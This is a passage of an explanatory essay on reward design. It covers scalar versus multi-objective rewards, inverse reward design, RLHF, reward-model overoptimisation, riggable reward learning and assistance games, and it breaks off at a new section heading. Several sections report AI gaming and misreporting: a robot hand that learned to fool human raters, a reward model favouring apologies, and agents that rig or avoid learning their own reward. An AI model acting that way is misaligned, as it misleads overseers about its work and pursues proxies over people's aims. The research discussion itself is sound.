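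Silver and colleagues treated scalar reward as the general problem and multi-objective learning as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. A method that handles vectors of any length therefore also handles scalars, while a scalar method can't handle longer vectors. This is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone needs longer vectors, since the extra generality would be useless if designers could always combine several objectives into one number without losing anything.

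### What the total hides

Combining goals into one number makes it harder for a designer to change priorities quickly. Suppose the taxi loses 1 point per minute and half a point per kilowatt-hour. A slow route takes 20 minutes and 4 kilowatt-hours, and a fast one takes 19 minutes and 6 kilowatt-hours, so both score −22. If energy then counts twice as much, the scores become −24 and −25. A taxi that has recorded time and energy separately can switch to the slow route at once, but one that has recorded only the −22 totals has to drive both routes again to compare them.

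Vamplew and colleagues favour agents that follow one policy while also learning which policies would be best under other priorities. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley give a reason to want this, which is that people's views on matters such as climate change, animal rights and public health can shift quickly.

Keeping the aims as separate numbers also lets someone other than the engineer choose the trade-off between them. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to the usual practice of adjusting the weights by trial and error until the behaviour is acceptable. For a reservoir that has to supply farms, generate power and avoid floods, this leaves an engineer to guess at a trade-off that a government should decide. Hayes and colleagues would rather train a set of policies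 and let officials compare the results. Trial and error can also stop far short of the best available compromise. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first got acceptable results from a single reward, and the second found better policies by trying several ways of combining the two aims.

Separate scores also let an agent explain its decisions better. If a household robot with only one score breaks a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected return by, say, 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog or gave that danger too much weight.

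Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that multi-objective learning generally takes more computing, and that the difference grows as objectives are added. They estimate that the approach makes up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. A designer who knew the right weights and expected them never to change would not need it.

### Several drives in one animal

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Hunger, thirst, sex and social contact are separate drives, and even an animal's appetite for salt depends on several signals, from taste receptors to detectors in the blood. The drives also work on different time scales, since pain needs an immediate response but hunger can wait for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward signal could combine such drives.

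This conclusion goes too far. A Markov reward can depend on the state, and an animal's state includes how hungry it is. One reward function could therefore give food a high value for a starving animal and almost none for a full one. Vamplew and colleagues allow that one region of the brain may hold something like a "common currency" for value, but object that its exchange rates change with context. A reward function that takes hunger as an input also has exchange rates that change. Animals do seem to have several signals, but that doesn't show that one could not be enough.

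They also accept that evolution selects only for reproductive success, and that an artificial agent trained on one reward might likewise develop several internal ones. They object on practical grounds, because designing the separate rewards directly should be easier than waiting for an agent to develop them.

### A compromise that no weighted sum chooses

The mathematical objection to a single number is stronger. Suppose a van carries water to two villages. In a day, it can deliver ten tanks to the first village, ten to the second or, because driving between them takes time, four to each. With a separate score for each village, the three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

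All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. A weighted sum can find only some of them. If the first village has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the extreme policies score 10w and 10(1 − w), and the balanced policy scores 4. One of the two weights must be at least a half, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and beats the balanced policy. On a graph, the balanced policy lies below the straight line that joins the extremes. If the van could deliver six tanks to each village, equal weights would choose the balanced policy.

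However, the operator could toss a coin each morning to decide which village gets all the water. Each village would then get five tanks a day on average, which is better than four. Hayes and colleagues cite a general result that if policies may include chance, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to build the whole Pareto front.

Suppose the utility is the amount of water the worse-off village receives. The average is what matters if the villages have storage tanks, because they can then live on an average of five. Without tanks, one of them goes without water every day. Researchers use a different criterion for each case.

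- The utility of the average return, or "scalarised expected returns", takes the average first. The coin gives (5, 5), with a utility of 5, and beats the balanced policy's 4.
- The average utility of the return, or "expected scalarised returns", judges each run first. The coin gives a utility of 0 every day, and the balanced policy gives 4.

The balanced policy is therefore worth having only if every run has to be balanced. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has zero utility on every run. If the utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, computing it from the average returns always gives the same result as computing it for each run and then averaging.

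Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. An employee with flexible hours can arrive late on some days and early on others, so the average matters. An employee who is fined for lateness needs to arrive on time every day. A patient choosing a treatment usually goes through it only once, and may object to a doctor who picks medicines at random.

A weighted sum doesn't favour choosing the village by coin toss, even where that is the best policy. With equal weights, the coin toss scores the same as sending everything to one village forever. With unequal weights, it scores worse than always sending everything to the village with the larger weight, so the designer has to add the coin toss by hand.

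Some problems need more than one criterion at once. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, imagine three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. The substance can do harm over a day, a month or years, and in their model harm sets in at around 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 units in 30 days. Sharing the task puts a colleague over the daily level, because even the next most skilled worker absorbs 28 units a day. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle each time scale separately rather than optimising for all of them together.

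### Which rankings fit a single reward

When each objective has its own Markov reward, a rule can rank policies by their expected returns on those rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if no weighted sum of the rewards gives the same ranking in a given environment, then no other scalar Markov reward does either.

The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Under a Markov reward, the expected return is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If two policies tie on every objective, the rule can't rank one above the other, so the scalar reward must give them equal returns. A linear function that stays the same whenever several other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of them, up to a constant.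 The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining group members' preferences into a preference for the group.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules, each of which fits a scalar Markov reward only in special cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a scalar Markov reward fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first objective, with the next one breaking ties | Every other objective is constant, or ranks policies in the same or exactly the opposite order |
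| Best worst case | By each policy's lowest score | The same objective has the lowest score under every policy |
| Thresholds | By how many objectives reach their target | All policies reach the same targets |
| One limit | By the first objective until it reaches a limit, then by the second | All policies reach the limit, none gets past it, or both objectives rank policies alike |

Giving one goal a very large weight does not guarantee it strict priority over another. Suppose safety has a weight of 1,000 and speed a weight of 1. A policy that is 0.0005 worse on safety and 1 better on speed loses half a point and gains a whole one, so its weighted sum is higher. With a weight of a million, the same thing happens at smaller differences in safety. Some weight would be large enough if the agent had a short list of policies to choose from. But policies can include chance, and adjusting the probabilities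 can make the difference in safety as small as one likes.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that strict priority can arise when preferences violate continuity, one of the five conditions in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. If the other conditions or a close variant of them hold, a reward can still represent the preferences, but it may be a vector whose entries are ranked by importance. They also describe a case that needs exactly two entries, in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. The agent then compares policies by the probability of avoiding that outcome and uses other rewards only to break ties.

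This rule is extreme if taken literally. A taxi that put avoiding collisions first would never leave the garage. Two policies also rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the second number would hardly ever matter. Many people who say that safety comes first probably want a limit on risk or a heavy weight on it, and a scalar reward can include such a weight.

Best worst case violates a different condition, independence, under which a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both. When utility is calculated from the average return, sending all the water to either village has a utility of 0, but choosing the village by coin toss has a utility of 5.

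### Caution, and keeping a way back

Skalse and Abate's second theorem proves that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another Markov reward's return. A designer therefore can't use such a reward to make an agent more cautious about risk. The reason is that if two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, one return must be a rescaled version of the other, plus a constant.

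The reason is that different runs can have exactly the same return. With γ at 0.5, successive steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, like the place values in a binary number. A run of two kinds of step can therefore reach any return between the two extremes, and many different runs tie. A second reward that preserves all these ties cannot change the scale of returns nonlinearly. The square-root reward described earlier avoids the theorem only because its state includes a running total.

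The theorem covers all conceivable runs, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. In an environment shaped like a tree, where every run ends at its own leaf, a designer could give each run any return. But the designer would need to know the whole tree in advance, and the reward might not work in other environments.

The third theorem is about instructions such as never to lose the ability to get back to the starting point. This instruction depends on what the agent could do, whereas a reward function normally depends on what it does. Suppose a robot goes through a door. It breaks the instruction in a building where the door locks behind it, but not in one where the door opens from both sides. The state and action may be the same in both buildings, so no single reward function is right for both. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such an instruction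 in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible.

For a designer who knows the building, this is less of an obstacle than the other two theorems. It matters more when an agent trains in a simulator and then works somewhere slightly different. Skalse and Abate sketch a remedy but haven't tested it. The agent would also learn to estimate how easily it could get back to the start, and its reward would depend on that estimate.

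### If only the best policy has to be right

All this assumes that the reward must rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate defend this assumption by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. A robot will probably learn an imperfect one, so the reward has to distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones.

Most of the difficulty disappears if the reward only has to identify the best policy. Any policy that makes a fixed choice in each state is optimal under a reward of 0 for its own choices and −1 for all others. This includes the van's balanced policy, which no weighted sum of deliveries ranks above all others. But the designer has to know the policy already, and the reward ranks all other policies by how often they depart from it, not by how much water they deliver.

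A Markov reward can also fail to express a goal when several policies should be equally good. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which three of the four possible policies are acceptable. For instance, a machine might dispense or withhold a tablet each morning and each evening, for a patient who may take at most one a day. It can dispense only in the mornings, only in the evenings, at both times or never, and only dispensing at both times is unacceptable. For dispensing only in the mornings to be as good as never dispensing, dispensing in the morning must be worth exactly as much as withholding. The same reasoning applies to the evening. But then dispensing at both times is just as good as the other policies, so no Markov reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal.

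A reward of −1 per tablet ranks all three above the fourth, but it doesn't rank the three equally, and an agent trained on it would learn to dispense nothing.

No Markov reward can express a rule of exactly one tablet a day. The returns for taking a tablet only in the mornings and only in the evenings add up to the same total as the returns for never taking one and taking one at both times, so the first two returns can't both be higher than the other two.

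Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, and ran it on small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. But random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers would run into the problem.

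*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that vector rewards with thresholds can separate any set of fixed-choice policies from the rest, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. For the rule of exactly one tablet, Miura's solution gives a reward of (1, −1) for each tablet and (0, 0) for withholding one. A policy is acceptable if its returns are at least 2 on the first number and −8 on the second, which sets a minimum and a maximum dose. With γ at 0.9, the four policies score 0, 5.3, 4.7 and 10 on the first number, so only the second and third meet both thresholds.

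The guarantee may require as many numbers as there are unacceptable policies, and an agent with ten states and four actions has over a million policies in all. Part of the improvement also comes from the thresholds, not the extra numbers. For example, with a reward of −1 per tablet and a minimum return of −8, a single number is enough to express the rule of at most one tablet a day.

### Giving the agent a memory

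Defenders of scalar reward can treat the tablet machine like the cleaning robot and let its state record whether it dispensed a tablet that morning. With a reward of −1 for a second tablet, the optimal behaviours are then exactly the acceptable ones.

Reward machines are a systematic way to do this. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says they keep enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, so that standard algorithms still work. In its mining example, an agent that reaches the market after the right series of steps earns 1 if it collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it collected platinum. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite work from 2025 that uses a running total to express goals such as keeping the return within a certain range.

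A designer could let the reward depend on the agent's entire history. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from such rewards, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. An agent with two actions can make over a billion sequences of 30 choices. Basing the reward on a single flag or running total from the history is manageable, but the designer has to know which flag or total the task needs.

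Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley think this reply concedes too much. Suppose an agent should maximise one objective while keeping another above a threshold. The total for the second objective may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so the agent can't receive its true reward until the run ends. In an environment with chance events, it also needs to know its totals so far to choose well. The designer therefore ends up giving the agent the separate numbers as part of its state, along with a sparse scalar reward calculated from them. They ask why the agent shouldn't learn from the separate numbers directly.

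They add that an agent with a ready-made scalar reward can maximise only the average utility of the return. It can't maximise the utility of the average return, because that depends on what happens across many runs and can't be read from a record of one. Defenders of scalar rewards could answer by treating a whole year of water deliveries as one run and rewarding the smaller of the two villages' annual totals. That reward would express the goal, but the van would receive it only once a year.

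### Whether every choice sets a price

According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem." They don't report his reasons, but one argument is that an agent has to act, and any action trades some objectives against others. Their own method also ends in a single number, since the agent applies a utility function to its vector of returns before it acts. One commenter on their post asked what the approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to combine the objectives before or after the agent learns.

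Not every choice reveals a set of weights. If someone could send ten tanks to one village or the other but sends four to each, no positive weights explain that choice.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise a more basic doubt about whether people can always compare outcomes, as completeness, another of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, requires. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, Abel and colleagues suggest that happiness and justice may have no common measure, and that the same may be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Chang gives the analogy of a stick and a billiard ball, which can be compared in length or mass, but not without specifying some such quality.

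A person who can't rank a walk against a breakfast will still end up doing one of them. That doesn't show that the two are equally good, because if they were, slightly better coffee would make the breakfast the better option, and it may not. A designer who writes a scalar reward still has to assign each option a number, and the agent will act on those numbers as if they reflected a real preference.

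Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want to keep scalar rewards, but they ask designers to learn what the five conditions exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho list several that can express more than a Markov reward, including hard constraints, strict priorities, "good enough" targets and formulas about the order of events. They also note that expressing more isn't the only consideration, because Markov rewards suit the efficient step-by-step calculations that many planning and learning algorithms depend on.

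A vector reward lets a designer leave some trade-offs between objectives undecided, if someone is available to decide them later. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could detect that people's preferred trade-off is uncertain, and ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has no time for either and must act on whatever trade-off it has. People can only review the decision afterwards.

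## The case that a written reward is only evidence of what the designer wants

A factory control system can ask someone about a loose parrot only if it is uncertain how much the parrot matters. An agent that takes its written reward as final has no such uncertainty, because the reward assigns a number to every outcome, including ones the designer never thought about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true objective, provided by a fallible person with particular situations in mind.

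The group, which includes the Berkeley researchers Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, compares this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. An agent could likewise work out which objectives would have led a sensible designer to write this reward for those situations. The reward here differs from the true objective because of the designer's limits, whereas Singh and colleagues had studied rewards that differ from it because of the agent's limits.

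### From the written reward to the true one

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward has no term for lava. The robot later encounters lava and drives straight into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to behaviour the true objective would rate highly in the training environment, but assume nothing about how well those rewards work elsewhere. In their model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and the robot must infer Alice's true weights, w. Let V(w) be the average true reward that the robot would earn in the training environment by following the reward Alice wrote. The probability that she writes that reward is proportional to exp(βV(w)), where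 β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at high β she nearly always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each set of true weights:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(βV(w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Without Z(w), weights that make all routes look good would seem likely whatever she wrote.

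Suppose the training map has one route over six squares of dirt and another over four squares of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 per dirt square and −3 per grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. If those are her true weights, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. If she actually minds both terrains equally, at −1 per square, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the robot took the worse one. Suppose also that β is 1 and that she could choose only between a reward that leads the robot over the dirt and one that leads it over the grass. She would choose the dirt reward with a probability of 99.8% in the first case and 12% in the second. If the robot initially considered the two cases equally likely, it should now be 89% confident in the first.

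Neither route crosses lava, so V and Z are the same whatever lava is worth. The written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

### Planning for the worst case

On a new map, the robot can take a shortcut across two squares of dirt and three of lava, or a detour across eight squares of dirt. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to dirt being worth −1 a square, and equal probabilities to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 a square.

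| How the robot plans | Short cut | Way round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the written reward literally | −2 | −8 | Short cut |
| Averages over the possible weights | −2 | −8 | Short cut |
| Assumes the worst possible weight | −32 | −8 | Way round |

Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot, because maximising the average reward is the same as planning with the average weight, which here is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward.

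They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings on every training square but different readings on lava, which one of them registered as the target. The robot couldn't determine which sensor's readings Alice had meant to reward, so it went to a target where both readings matched.

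In a harder version with 50 raw sensor readings per square and no lava indicator, the cautious robot still did well. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as a target before the robot had a chance to be careful.

The method can also make a robot miss good outcomes. If the unfamiliar squares had been gold, worth +10 each, the short cut would have earned 28, but the robot would still have avoided it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect robots to need to ask follow-up questions. They add that the inference fails if the robot's list of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one. Their experiments also used a simulated designer with a simple pattern of errors, so they don't show how real designers go wrong.

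Later researchers have made the same kind of inference from more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards. This approach reduced the designers' work and gave better results. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to estimate which reward functions fit a language model's behaviour and how much uncertainty remains.

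### Learning the reward from comparisons

People can also supply evidence without writing a reward at all. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 rests on a simple theory of how people compare two clips of behaviour, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B. If they are 2 and 1, a person should prefer A about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random in 10% of cases, which lowers the figure to 71%.

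The agent acts and learns from the predicted rewards while a program picks pairs of clips from its recent behaviour for a person to compare and, at the same time, the reward model updates on the answers. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained by a comparable method on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, where short clips are hard to judge, the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for a backflip.

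When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of clips only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The comparisons were evidence only about early behaviour, much as Alice's reward was evidence only about maps without lava.

Christiano and colleagues train several reward models and use their disagreement to decide which clips to show people. But the agent maximises the models' average prediction as if it were the true reward, so unlike the cautious robot, it doesn't allow for doubt when it acts.

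Developers later applied the method to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in 2022, human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

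Practice has changed since 2017. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty that discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy, and recommends checking the finished system against human judgements not used in training. Some newer methods fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers, including the firms that Barber and Denain describe, also train on automatic checks and written rubrics.

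### The reward model is also a proxy

A reward model learned from comparisons is still only an estimate of what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised hard against one. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels.

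They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they generated n answers to a prompt with a language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to train the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

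With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model. The coefficient α determines the early gains and β the later losses, and both can depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to Alice's skill.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

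Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That is good evidence for the formula in this setting.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra proxy point brings half a true point on average. The true score then rises more slowly than the proxy, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length.

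*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with only three possible answers. A model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, so the average is 0.74, but an irrelevant feature makes the proxy rank the rare answer highest. Mild optimisation raises the average because the proxy correctly ranks the 0.9 answer above the 0.6 one. Extreme optimisation makes the model give the rare answer every time, and the average drops to 0.4. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

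In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They also calculate that replacing the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the final score if the coefficients stayed the same each time.

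The gold model stands in for human judgement, which can itself be wrong. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The experiments leave out errors in human judgement, so they may understate the problem.

### More data and newer methods

Similar curves have appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits their curves well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that, with rubrics as the reward, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell while the proxy climbed to 72%.

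However, an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. It also cites 2025 work describing other patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

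Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the average gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much the answers vary in true quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit grows slowly with M because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves only gradually with more draws. If p is 1 and K is not the constraint, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also implies that the distance developers let a model move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

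Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The data rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

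*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent capable enough to know its environment and find the best policy for a fixed reward on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what matters. This holds whether the reward is written by hand or learned from human choices. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its abilities does valuable work. The argument assumes that nearly all outcomes are close to worthless, so optimising an arbitrary goal does far more damage than acting at random.

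One response is to restore the caution that Christiano and colleagues' agent lacked. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward where several value estimates disagree or where human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on small grids and simulated robots, with ratings from three simulated annotators. The method assumes that large errors come with disagreement, so it can miss a bias that every annotator shares, such as a liking for apologies.

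### When the agent can influence what it learns

Continuing to learn from people during use would help with situations that nobody foresaw, but it can let the agent push the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call such a learning process riggable. They imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. Even if the child loses a point under either career for asking her, the child gets 9, compared with 1 for asking the father.

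An agent may also avoid learning which reward it should pursue. In one grid experiment, both parents would say "doctor" if the agent asked which career to choose. Until it asks, the agent gives each career's reward a weight of one half, so it can collect the banker's money for a nominal return of 4.9. Asking would leave it with only the doctor's reward, worth at most 0.9. The agent learned to take the money without asking, and scored −0.1 on the doctor's reward.

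An agent can manipulate its reward even when it can't change the odds of each possible reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that rewards it for the other side's win instead. The switch leaves a reward for white winning and a reward for black winning equally likely, but the program will press it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore want learning to be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change.

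Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. For example, designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the real envelope, but gains nothing by doing so. The difficulty is working out what the designers would have written. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". This would apply to Silver and Sutton's user-adjusted reward.

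Their agents know how their actions will affect the reward and plan accordingly. Christiano and colleagues' agent doesn't plan this way, because it maximises the reward model's current predictions. It can still learn to fool people, as the robot hand did, because training reinforces whatever they approve of.

### Keeping the goal uncertain

Researchers who favour reward uncertainty respond by proposing assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Approval itself earns the assistant nothing, but learning what the person wants helps it earn more reward, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Because the goal exists before the assistant acts, its actions can reveal the goal but not change it, as Armstrong and colleagues require.

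Until recently, assistance games had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, 2025) introduced one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The person starts building a house they have in mind. The assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions, and both players earn +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. The assistant plans using a neural network's predictions of the person's next actions and the rewards.

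A simulated person working alone finished 71% of the house in 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the person finished 80% in 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house itself. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built only 7%, even after careful tuning. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it made the walls too tall and a player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra height.

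This is much stronger evidence than the lava maps, because it includes real people and a vast range of goals. But the range was known in advance, because the houses came from a dataset, and the reward for a finished house was easy to define. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. Without one, it may draw the wrong conclusion from what a person does.

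### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that any such model could recover what people value. The formulas for Alice's reward and for comparing clips both assume that people roughly maximise a reward, with some random error. But people's mistakes are often systematic. For example, they overweight losses and choose differently when someone rewords the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result that even a preference for simple explanations of behaviour can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person consistently acts against their own wishes.

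They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. Someone may prefer one answer because it is honest and another because it is kind. A reward model is trained only on which answer the person chose, so it has little basis for predicting what they would say about an answer that is honest but unkind. Some values may also have no common measure, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue. Preferences also change, partly through contact with AI systems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that whether a system satisfies people's stated preferences doesn't show whether it respects their choices or shapes what they want.

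Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects have agreed on. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off one value against another. They present their proposal as a research agenda, not a settled answer.

Defenders of reward uncertainty could accept much of this and apply their method to the standards, since changing the target doesn't remove the need for caution. People write a standard for an assistant with certain cases in mind, just as Alice wrote her reward for grass and dirt, so an agent should treat the text as evidence of what they meant. Training on the standard also requires someone or something to mark the agent's behaviour, and those marks are a proxy that the agent can over-optimise.

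That reply works less well when the person's goal changes. In the Minecraft game, the player has the same house in mind throughout. A real client might see a half-built tower that the assistant added by mistake and decide to keep it. This could count as helping the client discover what they wanted or as persuading them to want it, and a model with one fixed goal cannot represent the difference.

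## The case that reward trains behaviour and does not define the agent's goal

The assistant in the Minecraft game is built with the goal of earning a reward that only the player knows. Most reinforcement learning instead adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and any goals the trained agent has are a by-product. In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target," Alex Turner argued that reward is a tool for strengthening some ways of thinking over others, and that it is a mistake to treat it as the agent's goal or as a measure of how good an outcome is. Similarly, a dog trainer can use a biscuit to teach a dog without the biscuit being an accurate measure of obedience.

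### One step of training

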